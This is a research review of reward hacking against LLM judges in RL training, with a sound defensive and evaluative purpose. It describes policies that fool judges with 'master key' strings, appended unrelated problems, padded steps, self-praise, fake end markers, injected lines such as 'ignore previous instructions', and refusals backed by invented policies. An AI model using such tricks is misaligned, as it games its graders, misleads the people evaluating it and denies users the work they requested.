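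The policy had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. None of the baselines was a scalar reward model. One baseline judge scored responses from 1 to 10 given only the prompt and response, and the other was also given the reference answer. The best rubric method beat the judge without the reference answer by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA, which has an answer key. It beat the judge with the reference answer by only a small margin.

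A further experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had neither, 31.7% when it had a reference answer, and 32.0% when it had a rubric written without one. The rubric alone therefore helped about as much as the reference answer alone. With a rubric derived from a reference answer, the policy scored 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from rubrics written by people.

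Two other results complicate the idea that rubrics work because each criterion is checked separately. The best method in the main experiments, which beat the weighted sum, gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return one overall score. In a test of rubric design, removing the negative criteria left the HealthBench score at 37.2%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at anticipating the mistakes a policy will make.

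The published results for these 300-step runs are final scores, so quality might have peaked earlier without the results showing it. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a similar policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run whose gold score peaked around step 240 while the training reward kept rising. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both as the training judge and to grade the HealthBench responses, so a policy that exploited its grading errors in training could do so again in the evaluation, though this problem doesn't affect the GPQA gain.

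Rubrics helped small judges most, but the gain varied. Adding the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the boldest claim for cheap judges. Six low-cost configurations of two models graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort changed a judge's average score by at most 0.6% of full marks, and more expensive models graded no differently. Lin found no preference for longer answers or for answers from the judge's own model family.

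Lin's rubrics include the official answer where one exists, and that answer accounts for nearly all of their gain in reliability, which Lin measured as the share of score variation that reflects real differences between answers. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Most open-ended prompts have no official answer. Also, nobody had trained a policy to fool these judges.

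Checking criteria one at a time is also still hard for some models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three frontier models on medical responses. The fairly small GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 62%, mostly because it marked criteria as met when the panel did not. Developers can use a small judge, but they have to test which one works.

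### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The ideal trained policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential boosts high-scoring responses far more than middling ones. With a weak penalty, the policy soon writes almost only responses that the reward model ranks near the top. The reward model's errors in ranking lower responses then matter little, because the policy rarely produces those responses.

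To make this exact, rank the initial policy's responses from 0 to 1 by true quality, and again by the reward model's score. Let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the response that the reward model puts at rank $u$. The trained policy's win rate against the initial one is then a weighted average of these true ranks,

$$W = \int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv},$$

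and the weight $p(u)$ is largest at the top of the reward model's ranking. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so we can compare reward models at equal distances from the start.

Suppose a reward model ranks the worse half of responses correctly but ranks the better half in reverse order. The formula gives a win rate of 63% at a distance of 0.48 nats, 60% at 1.30 nats and 55% at 2.00 nats. This fall back toward the starting win rate of 50% is overoptimization. If the model reverses the worse half instead, the win rates at the same distances are 75%, 90% and 95%. The argument applies to any imperfect reward, including rubrics. It assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, but real judges sometimes score them differently.

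Reward models are trained on few excellent responses, because the initial policy rarely writes any. Developers can add some from stronger models, but a scalar model may then learn to reward those models' style. A rubric is meant to avoid this by listing only the criteria that matter, but two very good responses often get the same score. In one example, both responses correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compares the two and revises the rubric. The new version includes a criterion about urgent imaging, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. Repeating this with the top-scoring pair each time produces a rubric that separates great responses from good ones.

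This work does include a scalar baseline, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between the initial policy's own responses. On medical prompts, the policy trained with this baseline won 26.8% of comparisons with a stronger model. The win rate was 21.7% with unrefined rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four diverse pairs. Adding responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the scalar model's training data raised its policy's win rate to 30.7% but left the policy's HealthBench score at about 0.30. The policy trained with the refined rubrics scored 0.35.

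So the rubric format alone isn't enough to beat a scalar model. The comparison also somewhat favors rubrics, because GPT-4.1 both wrote them and judged the win rates. The scalar model learned from GPT-4.1 too, but only from its pairwise choices, which contain much less information than a list of criteria.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained for long enough in health and finance to see overoptimization. With unrefined rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then dropped quickly. With rubrics refined repeatedly on diverse responses, they declined only late in training. These longer runs compared rubrics only with one another, so they show that a better rubric delays overoptimization, but not whether a scalar model would have peaked sooner.

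## The case that judges which read and write text open new ways to be exploited

Sceptics start from an argument that applies to every kind of reward model. The policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed, so the reward model keeps having to score responses of kinds its developers never checked. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems, and the judge wrongly accepts an empty phrase on 60% of them. The policy then earns more by always writing the phrase than by attempting the problems, even if the judge grades every real attempt correctly. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, connect such failures with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

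This argument gives no reason to prefer a scalar model, which is just as fixed, but it casts doubt on whether better checking will solve the problem.

Sceptics also argue that judges have weaknesses that scalar models lack. A judge receives its instructions, the prompt and the response as one continuous text, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. A response can therefore include a claim that it is correct, or imitate an instruction to accept it, and the judge may comply. A scalar model can learn to reward a confident tone, but it has no written instructions for a response to override. Reasoning adds another weakness because the verdict depends on what the judge has just written, so if a response misleads the judge early in its reasoning, the verdict may follow from that mistake.

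### Ten responses that contain no answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the response and the reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, despite a small penalty on it. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Nearly all its other responses were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

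The researchers call such responses master keys, and they tested ten of them on other judges. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from two general-subject benchmarks and three math benchmarks: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (high-school competitions) and AIME (a harder competition). None of the ten responses answers anything, so every acceptance is a false positive.

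The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate across all keys and benchmarks, and its highest rate for any one key on any one benchmark. The accuracy column comes from VerifyBench, which tests how well judges compare ordinary responses with reference answers. All numbers are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
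|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 67.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts master keys more than four times as often. The last column matters most for training, because a policy needs only one key that works. General-Verifier, a small judge built for comparing answers, almost never accepts "Solution" in any language, but it accepts "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. Those problems are so hard that few policies could get as much reward by trying to solve them. The list of keys is also incomplete.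 GPT-4o accepted a slight rewording, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K problems.

These results are weaker evidence about reasoning judges than they might seem, because most of the judges answered without reasoning first. All the general-purpose judges were prompted to output only YES or NO, though o1 reasons before it answers anyway. General-Verifier had its own prompt, which called for step-by-step reasoning.

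### Why written reasoning and larger judges gave no reliable protection

Zhao and colleagues also had four of the judges reason in writing, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B, from 81% to 69% for LLaMA3-70B, and from 77% to 42% for LLaMA3-8B. It rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that reasoning and voting are unreliable defenses, which is fair because no judge reached a safe level, although three of the four improved. The experiment added reasoning and voting together, so their effects can't be separated.

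Larger judges weren't reliably safer. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest master keys, but its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agreed with GPT-4o's. False-positive rates rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and output YES when their own answer matches the reference, instead of comparing the reference with the response. They sometimes saw Claude 4 do this, but rarely other models. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, one of the general benchmarks, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so self-solving can't be the whole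 explanation.

The results with written reasoning also fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 96% of master keys on GSM8K, 81% on MATH and 38% on AIME, and the other three judges' rates also fell from GSM8K to MATH to AIME. A judge that solves the question itself would make this mistake most often on easy problems, where its own answer usually matches the reference.

If that is right, part of the weakness comes from grading against a reference answer. RM-R1 also solves reasoning problems before judging the responses, but it has no reference, so it must compare the responses with its own solution. Judges of essays or medical advice often have no reference either. Master keys are therefore strong evidence that a judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail on trivial ones, but weaker evidence about how often judges fail on open-ended tasks.

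### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Apart from the collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues tested judges on fixed strings. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with several verifiers. Their baseline was a program that compares the policy's final answer to a math problem with a reference answer. The answers such programs accept are almost always correct, but the programs they tested rejected about 14% of correct answers. One rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models.

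The researchers therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which a judge rechecks only the answers that the program rejects. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning at length. After GRPO on competition-style problems, the policy averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. GPT-4o served as the gold judge, and its reward stayed close to the training reward throughout, so the policy didn't exploit the smaller judge.

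Next, Huang and colleagues tried to make this judge more accurate. They sampled its reasoning on 1,000 problems, kept the samples whose verdict matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of them. They tested the fine-tuned judge on answers that the program had rejected. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 68% to 73%. Recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, rose from 49% to 62%.

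With the improved judge, the policy's training reward jumped after about 450 steps. GPT-4o's reward then fell steeply, and accuracy on the math benchmarks collapsed. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of random characters.

One of the judge's transcripts shows how written reasoning can produce such an error. The problem asks for the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer is 0.3, and the policy's answer is "{". The judge's reasoning fills in the missing number to get the set {0.3}, then treats a set with one element as equivalent to that element, and the judge accepts the answer. In another transcript, the policy's answer is gibberish. The judge's reasoning copies it out and stops, and the judge then declares it equivalent to the reference answer.

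The same judge failed on two other sets of training problems. With Skywork-OR1, another math set, the policy's best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with the program alone. With general science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA, down from 36.4% before training. But fine-tuning a reasoning judge doesn't always lead to exploitation. General-Verifier, which is also fine-tuned and also reasons in writing, produced better policies than the program alone on both sets, scoring 60.6% on the math benchmarks and 45.0% on GPQA.

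*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) repeated the comparison between the fine-tuned judge and the original after planting exploits in the policy's earlier training data. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. In control runs without planted exploits, no policy exploited its judge within 300 steps.

### Would a judge without written reasoning be safer?

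Huang and colleagues also tried the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a discriminative verifier that writes no reasoning, in the same hybrid setup. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward in every check up to step 550. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint trained with the original reasoning judge. The researchers recommend discriminative verifiers on this basis.

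This is the most direct evidence for the sceptics, but it comes from one run that continued only about 100 steps after the fine-tuned judge failed. The two judges also differ in size and training data, so their written reasoning may not explain the difference in their results.

The researchers then gave each judge 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 math problems. These included symbols, gibberish, claims such as "The answer is correct", orders to ignore previous instructions, and the words "Final Decision: Yes". The original reasoning judge accepted 12.3% of them, and the fine-tuned version accepted 18.8%. General-Verifier accepted 7.7%, while the two versions of xVerify accepted 0.1% and 0.4%.

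Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's low rates. First, a judge that writes before deciding produces text that a response can influence, whereas a discriminative verifier produces none. Second, training only on right-or-wrong decisions may teach a verifier to ignore style and wording. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would count against written reasoning itself.

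The paper concludes that all the judges that generate text are highly vulnerable, but its results vary widely between them. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-14B, which both wrote out their reasoning, accepted only 1.2% and 2.2% of the fake answers. A math-trained version of the 72B model accepted 12.0%, so size and reasoning alone don't determine how easily a judge is fooled.

Results for Qwen2.5-72B also differed widely: it accepted a lone period on 79% of MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues tested it, but accepted symbols of this kind 0.4% of the time when Huang and colleagues did. The prompts may explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues usually left out the question for judges without special training, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving it out nearly eliminated false positives on math. Huang and colleagues' prompt also told the judge to reject nonsense such as random strings. A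 false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and a developer can sometimes lower it by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

### Appended problems and self-praise

Symbols and stock phrases work because the judge doesn't detect that an answer is missing. Other exploits use real content to distract the judge from the task. Rahman and colleagues found one while training a 7-billion-parameter policy on math problems. Their judges received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, so this case is closer to open-ended tasks than the master keys are.

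The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add a different one that it could solve. One problem asks how many minutes a woman's morning walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which the problem didn't ask for. The multiplication was correct, and the judge gave the whole response full marks.

Rahman and colleagues trained policies with three judges, all fine-tuned from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first gave only a final verdict, the second also marked each solution step as correct or incorrect, and the third also explained each mark in writing. Policies trained with the two judges that marked steps reached full reward within 50 to 100 training steps. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge improved smoothly until about training step 400, then collapsed as well. Accuracy on competition problems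 fell to near zero in all three cases.

More elaborate judging therefore failed sooner. Written explanations don't seem to be the cause, since the judge that marked steps without explaining them failed just as quickly. Elaborate judging may fail sooner because an appended solution consists of many correct steps, so a judge that goes through them one by one reads mostly correct work before it reaches its verdict.

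Developers may also be tempted to build step marks into the reward, which gives the policy new ways to exploit it. In one version, Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the final verdict. With one wrong step out of five, the step marks contribute 0.32 to the reward. Adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises that to 0.384 without fixing the mistake. The policy learned to pad its solutions. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80, but took 39 by training step 270. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy put its entire solution into a single step.

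*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a subtler exploit by a policy trained to imitate computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal prints after a command. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The policy learned to raise its score without improving its predictions by inserting remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Real programs print success messages too, so the judge couldn't simply reject every such remark.

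The developers describe self-praise without measuring it, so their account shows that a policy can learn it but not how much reward the policy gains from it. Policies also learned self-praise in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where researchers had deliberately biased the judge toward it.

Self-praise is the exploit most likely to carry over to essays and advice, because a sentence like "this plan covers every risk you mentioned" can be either a helpful summary or an empty boast. Training a judge to distinguish the two is harder than training it to reject a lone colon, which is never a good answer.

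### Newer judges and repairs

Defenders of judges can reply that many of these results come from older or very small models. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 fake answers, most of them from the collection by Huang and colleagues. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one. That answer could still matter in training, but only if the policy produces it often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The same is true of the many phrases that researchers have found by searching for attacks on judges.

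Developers can also train a judge to reject a known exploit. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, labeled it incorrect and added it to the training data. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". Such a sentence sounds like the start of a good solution but doesn't answer the question. None of the ten master keys was among these examples.

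The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller one accepted master keys 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any key on any benchmark. The larger one accepted them 0.8% of the time on average, and at most 5.4%. They scored 94.5% and 95.2% on VerifyBench, so they hadn't simply become stricter with all answers. Training on English opening sentences also helped them reject master keys made of punctuation or words in other languages.

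However, the truncated solutions account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the 160,000 original examples, accepted 1.1% of master keys, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model with a general prompt. The labels for those examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of master keys. A judge can therefore be much more resistant than the model that labeled its training examples, provided that the labeling model grades ordinary responses well. The Master-RMs are answer-only judges, so their success doesn't show that reasoning judges are safe. The tests also used fixed strings, and a policy in training could find others.

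Rahman and colleagues fixed the appended problems without retraining the judge. A simple program gave zero reward to any response that had more than one final answer or any text after the final answer. With this rule, training became stable and the ranking of the judges changed. The judge that explained its marks, which policies had exploited fastest, now produced the best policy, which averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 33.5%, and one trained by checking answers against the key averaged 38%.

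*Qwen-AgentWorld* used several defenses against self-praise. Programs that check for exact correctness supplied a tenth of the reward. The judge required an exact match wherever only one output could be right, such as the contents of a file, so praise inserted there earned nothing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also removed the policy's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge. The first two defenses depend on knowing what the real computer would have printed, and essays have no comparable reference output.

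All these repairs came after someone had noticed the exploit. The exploits were easy to notice when responses shrank to two words or accuracy on math problems fell to zero. A policy that learns to praise its own medical advice would be harder to catch, because the responses stay long and fluent, there may be no answer key to show that they got worse, and a gold judge may also score the praise highly.

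## Policies trained against reasoning and answer-only judges

Two studies from 2026 trained some policies against reasoning judges and others against answer-only judges on open-ended tasks, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues found that the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained against answer-only judges and kept rising for those trained against reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues found that the gold judge usually preferred the policies trained against answer-only judges. However, the high scores in Liu's study came from a trick that also worked on the gold judge, and the reasoning judges in Raychev's study resemble a variant that also failed in Liu's.

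### General instructions, graded by a judge that reasons

Liu and colleagues started with Tulu 3, an open collection of prompts and responses covering many kinds of instruction. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length about each response and graded it from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. They then trained answer-only judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to output the gold judge's grade without reasoning first.

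The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and learned in two stages. They first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning along with its grades. GRPO then rewarded them for grades close to the gold judge's, using

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's grade and $\hat{s}$ is the training judge's. A grade that is two points off earns 0.95, and one that is nine points off earns 0. This second stage mostly fixed the form of the output. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of the outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping, and GRPO cut that share to under 1%. What these judges learned about grading therefore came largely from the gold judge's own reasoning.

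The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, for up to 1,200 steps. With answer-only judges, most policies eventually got the top grade of 9 from their training judge, but the gold judge's grades peaked and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, although larger ones delayed the fall and raised the peak. With the largest judge, the researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented the fall.

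With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the training judge's grades also climbed almost to 9, but this time the gold judge's grades kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### The refusal that earned a 9

The late jump came from responses that refuse the task and then praise the refusal. One prompt is a request for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. After 1,100 steps of training against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy outputs a refusal that cites a "platform policy" and offers other help. It then outputs a line marking the end of the response, as if the rest came from someone else. The text after that line praises the refusal as correct and quotes an invented policy that forbids essays, 350-word texts and advice about habits. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses and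 found this strategy throughout.

The gold judge gave the refusal a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the essay was forbidden, and credited the response for giving a reason and offering alternatives.

Similar tricks had appeared in early experiments, so the judge's instructions already marked where the response began and ended, and said to treat any response crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

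The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's response with a baseline model's. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On its hard prompts, which include software and math problems, the policy scored 39.1%, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-32B. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting policy.

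The gold score isn't evidence of resistance to overoptimization here. Policies trained against answer-only judges exploited errors that the gold judge didn't share, so its grades fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges exploited an error that the gold judge also made, so its grades rose along with the training judge's. A user who wanted an essay would be little better off with the policies trained against reasoning judges.

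The slow rise before the jump is more favorable to reasoning judges than the jump itself. For hundreds of steps, the gold judge's grades rose for policies trained against reasoning judges, without the collapse that eventually came with answer-only judges. The responses may have improved during those steps, but the only measure of that is the gold judge, which later proved easy to fool.

### What the high gold scores depended on

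Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the reasoning judges behaved differently. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows which judges gave the policies high grades by the end of training.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | High grades from |
|---|---|---|
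| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Training judge only |
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Training judge only |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Training judge only |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Training judge only |
| 8B reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Training judge only |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Both |
| 8B reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Both |

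The "GRPO only" judges skipped the imitation stage. They wrote out reasoning, but their training rewarded only the final grade, as J1's did. Policies exploited them much as they exploited answer-only judges, so writing out reasoning before grading was not enough to change the outcome.

Giving the answer-only judge rubrics didn't stop policies from exploiting it either. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge received it during both its own training and the policy's. Before the judge was trained, the rubric raised its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, the rubric added only two points. The judge used the rubric to give a single overall grade, and the experiment didn't test a judge that checks each criterion separately.

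The length of the reasoning mattered. The researchers had the gold judge reason with low, medium or high effort, then trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate each version. These judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards fastest and exploited their judge the most, as measured by the gold judge's grades. The medium-effort judge did better, especially with the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average its policies were worse than those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, 125,000 instead of about 164,000, because the researchers kept only those where the gold judge gave the same grade at low effort as at high effort.

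The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slowed the decline in gold-judge scores but did not prevent it. Policies trained against it reached a higher peak score than those trained against an answer-only judge of the same size. Policies trained against an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B reasoning judge, which had not been trained on the gold judge's grades, quickly earned high rewards from that judge, but their gold-judge scores improved little.

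Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain these results. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained only with GRPO agreed with the gold judge about as often as the 4-billion-parameter judge that was also trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, but the gold judge gave high grades only to policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The answer-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, and the policies trained against it still failed.

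Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and that supervising a judge's reasoning may be critical. But their refusal example suggests another explanation for the high gold scores. A training judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, such as treating a policy quoted in the response as genuine. Responses that the training judge wrongly scores highly are then more likely to get high scores from the gold judge too. An independent check on quality could distinguish the two explanations, for instance by having people rate the responses from before the refusals appeared.

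### Comparing two responses instead of grading one

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two responses. The reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice 94.8% of the time, and the answer-only judge matched it 90.0% of the time. The Llama policy generated a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's reward was the share of the others that it beat.

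As with grades, the policy trained against the answer-only judge did badly with the gold judge, and the one trained against the reasoning judge did well. With an adjustment for style, the latter scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model in the comparison.

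This policy used different tricks. It inserted markers such as "END OF FILE", repeatedly praised its own response, and extended the user's request with requirements that its response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked down the competing response for missing them. The 8-billion-parameter policy learned to manipulate GPT-4.1, which was probably much more capable, without training against it.

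### Stories, rated by a judge that doesn't reason

Raychev and colleagues used a narrower task, in which policies wrote short stories and judges chose the better of two. Their 32-billion-parameter gold judge first relabeled about 22,000 pairs of Reddit stories. Answer-only judges learned to imitate its verdicts. Reasoning judges received a GRPO reward for reaching the same verdicts. They had no example reasoning to imitate because the gold judge gives only verdicts.

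A bonus was also meant to reward the reasoning judges for judging a pair correctly in both orders. It had almost no effect because it doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO cancels that doubling when it divides by the standard deviation.

The policies learned through online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. Pairs with contradictory verdicts were dropped. Unlike the DPO experiments described earlier, which used a fixed set of responses, this setup lets the policy adapt to the judge's errors.

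To compare the policies, the researchers saved stories every ten steps for about 460 steps and had the gold judge decide matches between these snapshots. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A snapshot with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time.

The table shows how far the best snapshot trained against an answer-only judge was ahead of the best one trained against a reasoning judge of the same size.

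| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained against answer-only judges scored higher in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the lead excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven-to-one result. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the recorded matches, not variation between training runs, because each setting has one run per kind of judge.

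### Reasoning judges and the decline after the peak

The drop in Elo after the peak is a more direct sign of overoptimization. By the final snapshot, policies trained against answer-only judges had lost an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning judges.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two judges use separate scales, so only the directions of change are comparable. At step 460, this policy was slightly behind one trained against an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, although it had been well ahead ten steps earlier.

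Larger policies peaked sooner when trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With an answer-only judge, the largest policy didn't peak until step 450. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses earlier, though they can't confirm this from their data. If so, a reasoning judge that seems safe with a small policy may not be safe with a larger one.

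Training the reasoning judge for longer also didn't always produce a better policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the version from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300. The judge may have learned patterns specific to the Reddit stories in those last 50 steps. This is only one comparison, and it used fewer training prompts than the main experiment.

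Increasing judge size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, with a peak of 1,507 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter one. In a curve fitted to all 16 runs, based on each run's five best snapshots, each doubling of judge size is associated with 136 more points for answer-only judges and 116 more for reasoning judges.

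The researchers also trained policies with an answer-only judge at different values of $\beta$, the DPO setting that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to 1,122. Moving further from the starting point was therefore still helping, at least as measured by the gold judge, and these runs probably hadn't reached overoptimization.

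### How far to trust the gold ratings

A policy could get a high gold rating without producing varied or original writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. That policy also repeated lines more often than the matching policy trained against a reasoning judge. The gold judge compares individual stories, so it can't penalize a policy for starting nearly all of them the same way.

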